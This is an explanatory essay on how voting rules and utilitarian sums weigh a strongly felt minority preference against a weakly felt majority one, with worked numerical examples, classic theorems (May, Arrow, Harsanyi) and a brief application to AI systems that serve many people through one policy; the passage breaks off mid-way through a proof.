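# Strong minority wishes against weak majority ones: strength of preference in social choice and in AI systems that act for many people

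## The problem: many people who care a little, a few who care a lot

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine the preferences of several people into one decision. Most voting rules count which option each person prefers without counting strength of preference, which is how much the person cares about getting one option instead of another. This is harmless when everyone cares roughly the same amount, but it gives odd results when a large group slightly prefers one option and a small group strongly prefers another. Strength of preference has therefore long been a difficulty in welfare economics and democratic theory, and more recently in the design of AI systems that act for many people.

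Suppose 100 people must choose one of two options, A or B, for the whole group. Each person rates both options from 0 to 100. Sixty people mildly prefer A, with a gap of 10 points between their two ratings. Ten people strongly prefer B, with a gap of 70. The remaining thirty are indifferent. A wins a vote by 60 to 10, but if the group adds up the gaps instead, B wins by 700 to 600.

Kendall and Carey (1968) gave a domestic version of the problem in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*. Two couples have finished dinner and must decide whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music or sit and chat. Three of them have a preference but don't much care. Mr. Smith, who is tired and has had chamber music on all afternoon, cares enormously that they sit and chat. Kendall and Carey observed that some theorists find the answer easy and would let Smith have his way, because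 that is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel. The political scientist Robert Dahl had discussed a harder case in 1956, in which a bare majority mildly favored one side and a minority almost as large strongly favored the other. It is harder partly because of scale, since sixty strangers can't observe the other ten the way friends at a table can see that Smith is tired.

### Utility, welfare and two kinds of information

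A utility is a number that represents how good an option is for a person. The ratings in the example are utilities, and the following set fits the description above.

| Group | People | Utility of A | Utility of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly prefer A | 60 | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Strongly prefer B | 10 | 15 | 85 | 70 |
| Indifferent | 30 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Welfare is the total or average utility that the affected people get from an outcome. Here the total is 4,950 under A and 5,050 under B, or 49.5 and 50.5 per person. B's lead of 100 equals the difference between 700 and 600, because only the gaps affect the comparison. If the sixty all rated both options 20 points higher, each total would rise by 1,200 and B would still lead by 100.

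Under majority rule, the option that more people prefer wins, however strongly anyone feels. For each option, the formal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* counts everyone who likes it at least as much as the other, so the thirty indifferent people count for both sides (90 against 40) and cancel out. The sum rule adds up everyone's utilities for each option and chooses the one with the largest total.

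The two rules need different inputs. Ordinal information is which option each person prefers, and cardinal information also includes by how much. In the example, the ordinal information is that sixty people rank A first, ten rank B first and thirty rank them level. It would be the same if the ten had a gap of 1 instead of 70. Kenneth Arrow, who introduced the standard framework of social choice theory in 1951, allowed only ordinal information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, within this framework, it is meaningless to say that one person prefers B to A more than another prefers A to B.

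Cardinal information about each person separately is still not enough for the sum rule. If we halve all the ratings given by B's ten supporters, the new ratings describe each person's preferences as well as the old ones did, just as the same length can be given in inches or centimetres. But the gaps are now 35, B's support falls to 350, and A wins. Adding up the ratings also requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person's preference is stronger than another's. In the example, this comparison comes from the assumption that a point is worth the same whoever gives it.

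### When the minority wins

Let a minority of *k* people prefer B with a gap of *S*, and a majority of *m* people prefer A with a gap of *w*. Under the sum rule the minority wins when

*kS* > *mw*.

Dividing both sides by *kw* gives *S*/*w* > *m*/*k*, so the minority must care more by a larger factor than the majority outnumbers it. In the example, the ten care seven times as much and the sixty are six times as many, so B wins narrowly. B would still win with nine strong supporters (630 points to 600) but would lose with eight (560 to 600). If the sixty had a gap of 12 instead of 10, A would win by 720 to 700, so anyone who proposes to overrule a majority on these grounds needs fairly accurate numbers.

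People within a group will rarely have identical gaps, but the condition still applies if *S* and *w* stand for the average gaps on each side. Indifferent people do not affect the calculation.

When everyone with a preference cares equally, *S* and *w* are the same and the condition reduces to *k* > *m*, which no minority can meet. This is the basis of a utilitarian argument for majority rule. With equal stakes, majority rule maximises total utility and also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey generalised this result in 2010: when stakes differ, a majority vote maximises total utility if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to their stake. If each of the ten has seven votes and each of the sixty has one, B wins by 70 to 60. Majority rule is therefore the sum rule with every gap treated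 as equal, and the dispute is over whether to treat the gaps as equal in a given case.

### Giving strength more weight, or less

A strength-weighted rule is any rule that gives stronger preferences more weight, so that a minority can win. The simplest is the sum rule, under which a person who cares seven times as much has seven times the influence. Other rules give strength even more weight. If the group squares each gap before adding, the ten contribute 10 × 70² = 49,000 and the sixty contribute 60 × 10² = 6,000. B's narrow win under the sum rule becomes a margin of more than eight to one, because a person who cares seven times as much now has 49 times the influence.

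Squaring also makes the total depend on how much the gaps vary within a group. If half of the sixty had a gap of 5 and half a gap of 15, the average would still be 10 and A's total under the sum rule would still be 600. The squared total would rise from 6,000 to 7,500, because the keener half's contribution would rise by more than the other half's would fall.

More generally, one can raise each gap to a power *p* before adding, so that the minority wins when *kS*ᵖ > *mw*ᵖ. Setting *p* to 0 counts everyone who has a preference equally, which is majority rule, and setting it to 1 gives the sum rule. A power between 0 and 1, such as 1/2 (the square root), counts strength but dampens it. As *p* grows very large, the single strongest preference eventually decides the outcome. In the example, the winner switches from A to B when *p* is about 0.92.

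A veto is more extreme. If anyone with a gap above 50 may block the option they dislike, one person with a gap of 70 defeats the sixty. That person would also defeat 99 people with a gap of 50 each, whose strengths add up to 4,950. If both options have an opponent above the threshold, the rule produces no decision. Without a threshold, neither option can ever win, because A and B each have at least one supporter who can block the other.

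| Rule | Support for A | Support for B | Winner | People with a gap of 70 needed to defeat the sixty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 60 | 10 | A | 61 |
| Sum of square roots | 190 | 84 | A | 23 |
| Sum rule | 600 | 700 | B | 9 |
| Sum of squares | 6,000 | 49,000 | B | 2 |
| Veto above a gap of 50 | no veto | 10 vetoes | B | 1 |

So a proposal to "let strong preferences count" needs to specify how much they count. The minority needed to outvote the same sixty people is 23 if votes are weighted by the square root of preference strength, but only 2 if they are weighted by its square. An argument that supports the sum rule may not support a veto at all.

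Two other kinds of rule resemble strength-weighted ones but work differently. Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, also adds up powers, but of each person's level of utility rather than of the gap. With square roots of the levels in the first table, and leaving out the indifferent thirty, B wins by about 495 to 484. If every gap stays the same but the sixty are badly off (10 under A, 0 under B) and the ten are comfortable (30 under A, 100 under B), the sum rule still picks B by 100 points, while the prioritarian total picks A by about 245 to 100. The prioritarian result depends on where each person's gap lies on the scale, which strength of preference does not determine.

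The other is the Borda count, in which voters rank the options and each option gets points according to its place in each ranking. Moulin (2002), in *Voting and Social Choice*, describes 26 voters and three candidates. Fifteen voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c* and eleven rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority prefers *a* to each rival, but with two points for a first place and one for a second, *b* wins by 37 to 30. Borda defended this result on the grounds that the eleven dislike *a* more than the fifteen dislike *b*, but the ballots contain only rankings. Moulin points out that the points are a mechanical substitute for cardinal utility and have no connection with how intensely the voters feel. An enthusiast and a lukewarm voter who submit the same ranking have the same influence, and with only two options the Borda count always agrees with majority rule.

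### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Writers on the subject often run together three questions: whether strength of preference should count, whether anyone can know how strong a preference is, and whether people can game a rule that counts it. Moulin raises all three in a few lines on why elections use rankings, where he allows that measuring welfare cardinally may be "unfeasible, unreliable, or ethically untenable". One difficulty is knowledge. If Ann favours Jones for office and Bob favours Smith, it is typically impossible to tell whose gain would be larger, since each would have to work out the effect of every decision the winner might take. Moulin also objects that a minority of fanatics would have more influence than the quiet majority. This is an ethical objection, because it would hold even if the fanaticism were genuine. He adds a point about incentives, that people who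 fake fanaticism would have more influence than people who tell the truth.

An answer to one of these leaves the others open. Suppose a meter could measure everyone's true gap on a common scale. It would solve the problems of measurement and faking, because nobody would have to ask people how they felt. But it would give the sixty no reason to yield to the ten, and a person who thinks everyone deserves an equal say would still choose A. Conversely, someone convinced that strength should count might still favour majority rule in practice, reasoning that the only available evidence is what people report about themselves.

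People may also change those reports once they know what the group will use them for. In the example, if just two of the sixty claim a gap of 100 when their true gap is 10, A's support rises from 600 to 780, enough to win. Under majority rule between two options, exaggerating does not help, because a person who prefers A can do no better than vote for A. This is a real advantage in collecting honest answers, but it has no bearing on whether a strong wish, honestly held, deserves more weight than a weak one.

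### One policy for many people

An AI system could avoid the conflict by giving the sixty A and the ten B, but not if it serves everyone through one policy, meaning one general way of behaving. Making such a system respect human preferences "becomes a problem of *social choice*", as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that one such choice per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing wishes. An AI that inferred wishes directly might do better. The AI researcher Yudkowsky proposed a system of that kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which is the source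 of the proportions in the example. Under his proposal, a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10%.

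## Should stronger wishes count for more than numbers?

Majority rule ignores how much people care, and many of its defenders do not see this as a defect. They argue that no other rule treats voters and options equally, and that majority rule serves people well as long as their stakes are similar. Their opponents reply that giving a mild wish the same weight as a desperate one is not equal treatment.

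### May's theorem

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May. Each person favours A, favours B or is indifferent, and a rule turns these votes into a win for A, a win for B or a tie. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, set four conditions for such a rule:

- It gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
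- It treats voters equally (anonymity). If two people swap votes, the result stays the same.
- It treats options equally (neutrality). If everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
- It responds positively to votes (positive responsiveness). If A is winning or tied and someone moves towards A, A wins.

Majority rule meets all four conditions, and May proved that no other rule does. Hansen's (2009) slides of the same title go through the proof in steps, which the earlier example of 100 people can illustrate. Because the rule ignores who cast which vote, only the number of people on each side can matter. Suppose ten people favour A, ten favour B and eighty are indifferent, and the rule picks A. If the twenty all switch sides, equal treatment of options requires the rule to pick B. But there are still ten votes for each option, so equal treatment of voters requires it to pick A again.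 It can't do both, so an even split must be a tie. Now let fifty of the indifferent people come out for A, one at a time. The first breaks the tie in A's favour, and each later one keeps A ahead, so A has to win the vote of 60 to 10. The same reasoning applies to B.

Each condition rules out some voting rules. Hansen shows that counting one person's vote twice violates equal treatment of voters, and that requiring a two-thirds majority for A but not for B violates equal treatment of options. A rule that declares a tie unless everyone agrees violates positive responsiveness, because one more supporter usually doesn't change the result. Some violations have good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a jury, which may need a large majority to convict because the law presumes innocence.

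The theorem covers only two options. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. If a third of a group ranks the options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and the last third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*, then majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*.

A more important limit here is that May's voters cannot report how much they care, so strength of preference is excluded before any of the conditions apply. If they could report the gap between how much they value A and B, the sum rule would pass the same tests. Swapping two people's gaps leaves the totals unchanged, reversing everyone's preference reverses the result, and a person who comes to care more about A can only help A. Adding up the square roots or squares of the gaps would pass too. So May's conditions single out majority rule only among rules that ignore strength of preference, and they give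 no reason to ignore it.

### Majority rule when stakes are equal

Majority rule maximises total welfare when everyone has the same amount at stake. In 1969, Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor developed an argument that also defends it from each voter's own point of view. Suppose you are equally likely to prefer either option in any future vote, and you gain the same amount whenever your side wins. Majority rule then gives you the highest expected utility.

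Under majority rule with three voters whose preferences are independent, you lose only if both of the others disagree with you, so you win 75% of the time. If option A needs a unanimous vote, you always win when you oppose A but win only a quarter of the time when you favour it, for an average of 62.5%. If one of the three decides alone, that person always wins and the other two win half the time, for an average of about 67%.

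In *Majority Rule Revisited* (1972), the political scientist George Carey tried to describe a situation in which this defence would fully apply. Five shipwrecked men on a raft must sail either north or south. To make a majority vote seem right, Carey adds the assumptions that the men know equally much about the trade routes and are the same age, since otherwise a man of 21 might deserve more say than a sick man of 75. These assumptions are meant to ensure that the decision affects everyone equally. Carey concludes that majority rule has its strongest moral defence only when this is so, which is rare in political decisions.

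Majority rule can still be the best choice when some people have more at stake than others. In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, Schmitz and Tröger (2010) studied people who do not yet know which option they will prefer or how strongly. They compared the rules that treat voters equally and never give anyone a reason to misreport a preference. In many settings, majority rule gives everyone the highest expected utility of these rules. It can lose this advantage when people's preferences are correlated.

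Strength of preference can also affect an ordinary election, because voters can stay at home. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015) showed that when voting is voluntary and takes some effort, majority rule maximises total utility in large elections. People who care more are more willing to make the effort, so they turn out at a higher rate. Suppose 60 million people mildly prefer A and 10 million strongly prefer B. If 10% of the first group and 70% of the second vote, B wins by 7 million votes to 6 million. But voting takes more effort for some people than for others, and someone who can't get time off work may care a great deal and still not vote. Where everyone votes, as in most committees, turnout can't reflect strength of preference.

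### Dahl's intensity problem

Majority rule can waste a lot of welfare when it ignores how strongly people feel. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) imagine a town deciding whether to build a park. The park is worth $100 to each of 10,000 people, while 11,000 others would each lose $2. The majority blocks the park, although building it would bring a net gain of $978,000.

In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl considered a lukewarm bare majority opposed by a passionate large minority. He thought that even someone who accepts majority rule when both sides care equally might find it intolerable in this case. The political scientist Henry Mayo granted that, in such an artificial case, letting the lukewarm side win would offend common sense and fair play. But Kendall and Carey report that he believed such a situation would not arise, except possibly with permanent minorities.

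People who lose one vote can hope to win the next, but members of a permanent minority may lose every vote on the matters they care about most. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule conflicts with political equality, because numbers are a form of power and a persistent minority always has less of it.

According to Wikisum's notes on Dahl, part of an archive of graduate students' reading notes, he considered judicial review and the equal representation of states in the US Senate, and concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem of a majority with weak wishes outvoting a minority with strong ones. The Senate gives extra power to people in small states, who may or may not be the people who care most about a particular bill. Dahl thought that values shared by most citizens are the main protection for minorities, because they rule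 out the most oppressive policies before anyone votes on them.

Dahl also thought that active groups in a democracy such as the United States usually get a hearing, which he called "minorities rule". Krouse (1982), in *Polyarchy & Participation*, objects that Dahl presented this as a description but in effect approved of it, and of the apathy of most citizens on which it relied. Counting strength of preference is also difficult because political activity doesn't always reflect it. An organised group with money can be very active about something its members care about only moderately, while poor or scattered people may do little about something that matters greatly to them.

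### Kendall and Carey's reply

Kendall and Carey thought that strength matters because losers have to cooperate. In their example, if two couples go to the movies when Mr. Smith is tired, he will go grudgingly and the evening will suffer. A government also needs cooperation from people who are outvoted. If it ignores intense opposition, it becomes unstable and makes its own goals harder to achieve. Kendall and Carey therefore wanted a political system in which each side can correctly predict how strongly the other will react. They doubted that ordinary voters could do this in an election, and had more faith in the institutions that *The Federalist* defends.

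Kendall and Carey explicitly rejected the view that strong preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". Their argument is prudential, so it has the awkward consequence that strength matters only when ignoring it would cause trouble. An intense minority that cannot withhold cooperation gains nothing. Kendall and Carey thought the American system probably deserved an A+ for letting each side anticipate the other's reaction before the Civil War, but enslaved people, who had the most at stake in that conflict, had no vote.

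### The argument for weighting strength

To show that a strong wish deserves more weight in its own right, one needs a moral argument. The usual one runs as follows:

1. Equal interests deserve equal weight, whoever has them.
2. A stronger preference marks a larger interest.
3. Therefore a stronger preference deserves more weight.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. In their view, equal votes express equal respect only when stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election. If a whole nation votes on the affairs of each village, everyone has the same power but nobody has much control over the place where they live, so letting each village decide its own affairs shows everyone more respect.

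The argument is incomplete because giving equal weight to equal interests does not settle how much extra weight a larger interest should get, or whether many small interests can outweigh a large one. Someone could accept both premises and still add up the square roots of people's interests, or deny that any number of mild inconveniences could justify one severe injury. The sum rule also assumes that interests add up, so that seven people with a gap of 10 balance one person with a gap of 70. The main formal argument for adding is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which the next section explains.

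### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more utility from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If total utility is all that counts, everyone else should give up everything for the monster. In the example of 100 people, one person with a gap of 601 would outweigh the sixty supporters of A. A scale from 0 to 100 prevents this, but it leaves out most of what that person feels.

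The utility monster case is a challenge to adding up interests, because the result seems wrong even though nobody has misjudged the monster's interests or given them extra weight.

Derek Parfit replied that we can't really imagine such a being. Its life would have to be millions of times better than that of a very well-off person, so our reaction to the case may be unreliable. His reply is less reassuring if such beings could exist, and Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argued in 2021 that people might one day build digital minds that turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than humans do.

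Giving less weight to very strong preferences makes it harder for one person to outweigh many, but still possible. If the group adds the square roots of preference strengths, one person needs a gap of more than 36,000, instead of 600, to defeat the sixty. Always helping the worst-off person avoids Nozick's monster, but it can mean spending enormous resources on a tiny improvement for someone who is extremely miserable. Majority rule doesn't solve the problem either, since it allows 51 people to take everything from the other 49. Nozick's case supports limiting what a group may demand of anyone more than it supports counting every preference the same.

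### Expensive tastes

In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately cultivates a taste for luxuries such as plovers' eggs, until ordinary food no longer satisfies him. A society that aims to satisfy everyone equally must then give Louis more than other people. Dworkin thought this unfair, because people should take responsibility for their own tastes and satisfy them out of a fair share of resources.

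Dworkin was arguing against equality of welfare. The sum rule treats Louis differently, because if a dollar now buys him less satisfaction than it would buy someone else, the other person gets it. But a similar problem appears when a group must choose one policy for everyone. Suppose each of B's ten supporters originally had a gap of only 10, and spent years building up their enthusiasm until the gap reached 70. Their total support has risen from 100 to 700, and the sixty now lose because the ten strengthened their own preferences.

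One answer is that the origin of a preference doesn't matter. The ten would still be very unhappy under A, just as a mountaineer's broken leg still hurts even though nobody made him climb. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued instead that people deserve help with expensive tastes they could not have avoided acquiring. This seems fairer, but ballots don't show how people acquired their preferences, and two people with the same gap may have acquired it in different ways.

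### The fanatic

Some strong preferences don't seem to reflect large interests. In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon described a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. If he were hungry, other people might have a duty to feed him. It doesn't follow that they have an equally strong duty to help with the monument, even though he wants it more than food.

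Defenders of strength-weighting can respond by counting interests instead of feelings. Brighouse and Fleurbaey define stakes in terms of human flourishing, and say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn extra power. This removes the fanatic's advantage, but somebody has to decide what other people's interests are. The man with the monument would say that it is the most important thing in his life, and whoever weighs his interests must either accept this or claim to know his interests better than he does.

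The philosopher R. M. Hare was willing to count the fanatic's preference at full strength. He argued that hardly anyone has a wish strong enough to outweigh the combined suffering of its victims. That is plausible for a lone fanatic, but less so when a large population is mildly hostile to a small group. If 1,000 people each have a gap of 20 in favour of a persecution, and its 100 victims each have a gap of 100 against it, the totals are 20,000 for and 10,000 against, so the persecution wins under the sum rule.

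### Wishes about how other people live

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, which concern what other people should have. He argued that external preferences should not count.

Dworkin's example is a town that can build either a swimming pool or a theatre. To add numbers, suppose 40 swimmers prefer the pool with a gap of 20, and 30 theatregoers prefer the theatre with a gap of 30. The theatre wins by 900 to 800. But 30 other people never swim or go to plays, and prefer the pool with a gap of 5 because they admire athletes. Counting them raises the pool's total to 950, so the pool wins. Dworkin called this a form of double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their own wishes and again from other people's wishes on their behalf. When the external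 preference is contempt, its targets lose because other people's low opinion of them counts against their own wishes.

The proposal would exclude the preference of the 1,000 persecutors, which is entirely about how others should be treated. But it would also exclude sympathy, so if a resident wanted a ramp built for disabled neighbours, that wish would not count. The two kinds of preference are also often mixed. A white student who says he would learn better among white classmates is describing his own education, but his preference depends on a prejudice about other people. Dworkin thought this difficulty was a reason to have rights, because no vote could reliably separate the two kinds.

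Majority rule has the same weakness. It gives a full vote to someone who supports the pool out of admiration for swimmers, while the sum rule at least gives that person's gap of 5 little weight.

### People who have learned to want little

People can also have only a weak preference for something that would benefit them greatly. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences "adaptive" when people adjust them to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for what seems impossible. He cited a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, a year after a severe famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with only about one in forty widows, although widows there were typically more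 deprived.

Any strength-weighted rule has a serious problem: it penalises people for having adapted to hardship. Suppose a town can build a clinic or a car park. The clinic would greatly help 55 poor residents, but they have long done without one and rate it only 10 points above the car park. The other 45 residents are comfortable, used to convenience, and rate the car park 20 points above the clinic. The sum rule, which adds up these differences, picks the car park by 900 to 550. Majority rule picks the clinic by 55 to 45, because each vote counts equally however weak the preference behind it.

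Majority rule does not help once the 55 have adapted so far that they no longer want a clinic at all. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can stay healthy or read, instead of how satisfied they feel. Others would count the preferences people would have if they knew more and had real alternatives. Both approaches would give the clinic more weight, but both require someone to judge what poor residents need better than the residents currently do. As with the fanatic, defenders of strength-weighting can keep the premise that a stronger preference marks a larger interest only by correcting some of people's actual preferences.

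### Rights

Many political systems keep majority rule but limit it with rights. A right keeps some matters from being decided by how many people want something or how strongly they want it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, each person alone should decide whether to sleep on their right side or their left. Rights over religion or bodily safety work in the same way, and can protect even one person against everyone else.

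Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that rights follow from giving people power in proportion to their stakes. If only one person has a stake in a decision, that person should have all the power over it. This works only if external preferences, which are preferences about other people's lives, don't create stakes. A neighbour who feels sick at the thought of someone else's religion has a strong preference about it, and if decisions were made by adding up the strength of everyone's preferences, enough such neighbours could forbid that religion.

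A right protects its holder however weak the holder's preference is. Someone who goes to church out of mild habit may continue to go, even if a thousand neighbours passionately object. Rights do not help people with strong preferences that no right covers. Neither Mr. Smith, who wants a quiet evening, nor the 10,000 people who want a park have a right to what they want. Rights reflect a society's earlier judgement about which interests are important for people in general, and they do not vary with how much a particular person cares.

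Individual rights can lead to a result that everyone likes less than an available alternative, as Sen showed in 1970. In his example, two men, one prudish and one not, have a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, and would next prefer to read it himself. If each man decides whether he reads the book, the prude doesn't and the other man does, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. The conflict depends on each man's wishes about what the other reads, so someone who agrees with Dworkin can say that those wishes should not have counted.

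A guaranteed minimum of welfare works somewhat like a right, and a later section describes floors of this kind in AI training.

### Supermajority requirements

A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to approve a change, often two-thirds of the votes. It protects large minorities that want to keep things as they are. Posner and Weyl suggest that it appeals to people who are in the majority today and expect to be in a minority later, because they give up some narrow victories of their own in return for being able to block narrow victories by their opponents.

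A two-thirds requirement would not help B's ten supporters in the example of 100 people. Of the 70 people with a preference, 60 favour A, which is about 86%. Whether a minority can block A depends only on its size, so 24 opponents out of 70 could do so even if none of them cared much.

Which side wants change also matters. The park's 10,000 supporters would need to win over 501 opponents under majority rule, but 4,000 under a two-thirds rule. Posner and Weyl point out that a minority that would benefit greatly from a new civil rights law likewise has to assemble a larger coalition to pass it.

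Krishna and Morgan showed that when voting is voluntary, a two-thirds rule produces the outcome that maximises a weighted total of utility, in which the utility of people who oppose the change counts four times as much as that of people who support it. This weight is the same however much the opponents care.

Requiring unanimity protects every opponent, but it also lets anyone block a decision in the hope of a concession. Posner and Weyl conclude that existing systems give minorities either too little power or too much, and that none matches their power to the strength of their interests. They propose quadratic voting, in which people can buy extra votes, each at a higher price than the last.

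The ancient Spartan assembly used a voting method that responded directly to strength of preference. Members shouted, and judges shut in a nearby building listened for the loudest cry. A determined minority could outshout a larger group that cared less, provided the judges could tell strong feeling from mere loudness.

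## What strength of preference means and whether it can be compared

The sum rule needs cardinal utilities that are comparable between people. Economists can get each person's utilities from choices between gambles, but they cannot use these choices to compare one person's utilities with another's.

### Measuring one person's preferences with gambles

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from the risks a person is willing to take. Suppose a town will build a pool, a library or a car park, and Ann ranks them in that order. To find out where the library falls between the other two, we offer her a choice between the library for certain and a gamble that gives her the pool with probability *p* and the car park otherwise.

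She takes the gamble if *p* is 0.9 and keeps the library if *p* is 0.5. Suppose she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7. If we give the car park a utility of 0 and the pool a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the library must also have a utility of 0.7. Ann's preference for the library over the car park (0.7) is therefore more than twice as strong as her preference for the pool over the library (0.3).

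The numbers also predict other choices. If a playground has a utility of 0.4 for Ann, a coin toss between the library and the playground should be worth 0.55 to her, the same as a 55% chance of the pool and a 45% chance of the car park. The method works only if her choices fit together in this way. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four conditions:

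- Ann can compare any two gambles.
- Her preferences contain no cycles.
- Mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two gambles doesn't change which one she prefers.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Real people sometimes break the third condition, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could give the car park 20 and the pool 220, which would put the library at 160. The gaps would then be 140 and 60 instead of 0.7 and 0.3, but their ratio would still be 7 to 3, and Ann would make the same choices. We can therefore choose the zero point and unit of her utilities freely, as with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

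It is less clear that gambles measure how much Ann cares. A cautious person will give up the library only for a very good chance of the pool, so she gets a high number for the library even if she feels it lies halfway between the car park and the pool. Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls both objected that such utilities merely express attitudes to gambling (Harsanyi, 2008, *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*). One alternative, which Franz Alt worked out in 1936, is to ask people to rank changes. Ann would say whether replacing the car park with the library matters more to her than replacing the library with the pool. This takes gambling out of the question, but it relies more on what she says about herself.

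### Why one person's numbers can't simply be added to another's

Bob likes the car park most and the pool least. He is indifferent between the library and a 60% chance of the car park. If we give each person's favourite a utility of 1 and their least favourite 0, the library wins.

| | Pool | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |
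| Total if Ann's numbers are five times as large | 5 | 4.1 | 1 |
| Total if Bob's numbers are five times as large | 1 | 3.7 | 5 |

But the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary, so we can multiply either person's utilities by 5, and then the pool or the car park wins instead, depending on whose we multiply. All three sets of numbers fit every choice that Ann and Bob would make between gambles, so we can't tell from their choices which set to add up.

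### Arrow's theorem

Arrow's impossibility theorem is the most famous result about what a group can do without comparing people. It concerns rules that turn everyone's rankings into a ranking for the group. Arrow asked for a rule with five properties:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
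- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

He proved that no rule has all five when there are three or more options. Majority rule fails only the second, because of the cycles described earlier.

The Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking, fails the fourth condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fifteen voters rank four options and *z* beats *x* by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes her ranking from *y*, *x*, *z*, *w* to *x*, *y*, *w*, *z*. Now *x* beats *z* by 52 to 51, although she preferred *x* to *z* in both rankings and nobody else changed theirs.

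The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still holds when a rule receives everyone's cardinal utilities, which carry information about strength of preference, instead of only their rankings, if those utilities can't be compared across people. Under the fourth condition, the group must rank A and B using only the utilities of A and B. Suppose these are 55 and 45 for one person and 15 and 85 for another. Each person's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so we can rescale 55 and 45 to 1 and 0, and 15 and 85 to 0 and 1. The only information left is which option each person prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

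Comparisons between people do remove the impossibility. If a point is worth the same whoever gives it, the sum rule satisfies all five conditions, restated for utilities. A group can instead compare only levels of welfare, judging who is worse off but not by how much, and choose the option under which the worst-off member does best. In the example of 100 people, the lowest utility is 15 under A and 45 under B, so this rule picks B. It would still pick B if B had one strong supporter instead of ten, because it depends only on the lowest utility under each option, not on the sum of people's gaps.

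Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both welfare levels and the gaps between them are comparable, the available rules must ignore a range of questions about how welfare is distributed.

The comparisons also don't have to be exact. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. We can be confident of this without knowing how to match Nero's utilities exactly with theirs. Sen calls this partial comparability.

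Rough comparisons of strength between people are enough to decide a case unless it is close. In the example of 100 people, suppose that a point from one of B's ten supporters is worth *r* points from one of the sixty people who prefer A. B wins under the sum rule if 700*r* is greater than 600, which means *r* must be above about 0.86. If we know that *r* is between 0.9 and 1.2, we can choose B. If we know only that it is between 0.5 and 2, we can't tell which option has more support. But if B had thirty strong supporters instead of ten, *r* would only need to be above about 0.29, so we could choose B even with the wider range.

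### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a sum of utilities from premises that do not mention adding. There are three of them:

1. Each person's preferences over gambles meet the four conditions for measuring utility.
2. The group's preferences over gambles meet them too.
3. If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if in addition someone finds it better, the group prefers it.

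It follows that the group must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof with little mathematics, which a simple case can illustrate. Suppose Ann and Bob might each receive a gift, and each cares only about their own. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether both get their gifts or neither does. In another, it decides whether only Ann gets hers or only Bob gets his. Ann has a 50% chance of her gift either way, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent between the gambles, so by the third premise the group must be indifferent as well. If *V* is the group's utility, the second premise gives

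½*V*(both) + ½*V*(neither) = ½*V*(only Ann) + ½*V*(only Bob).

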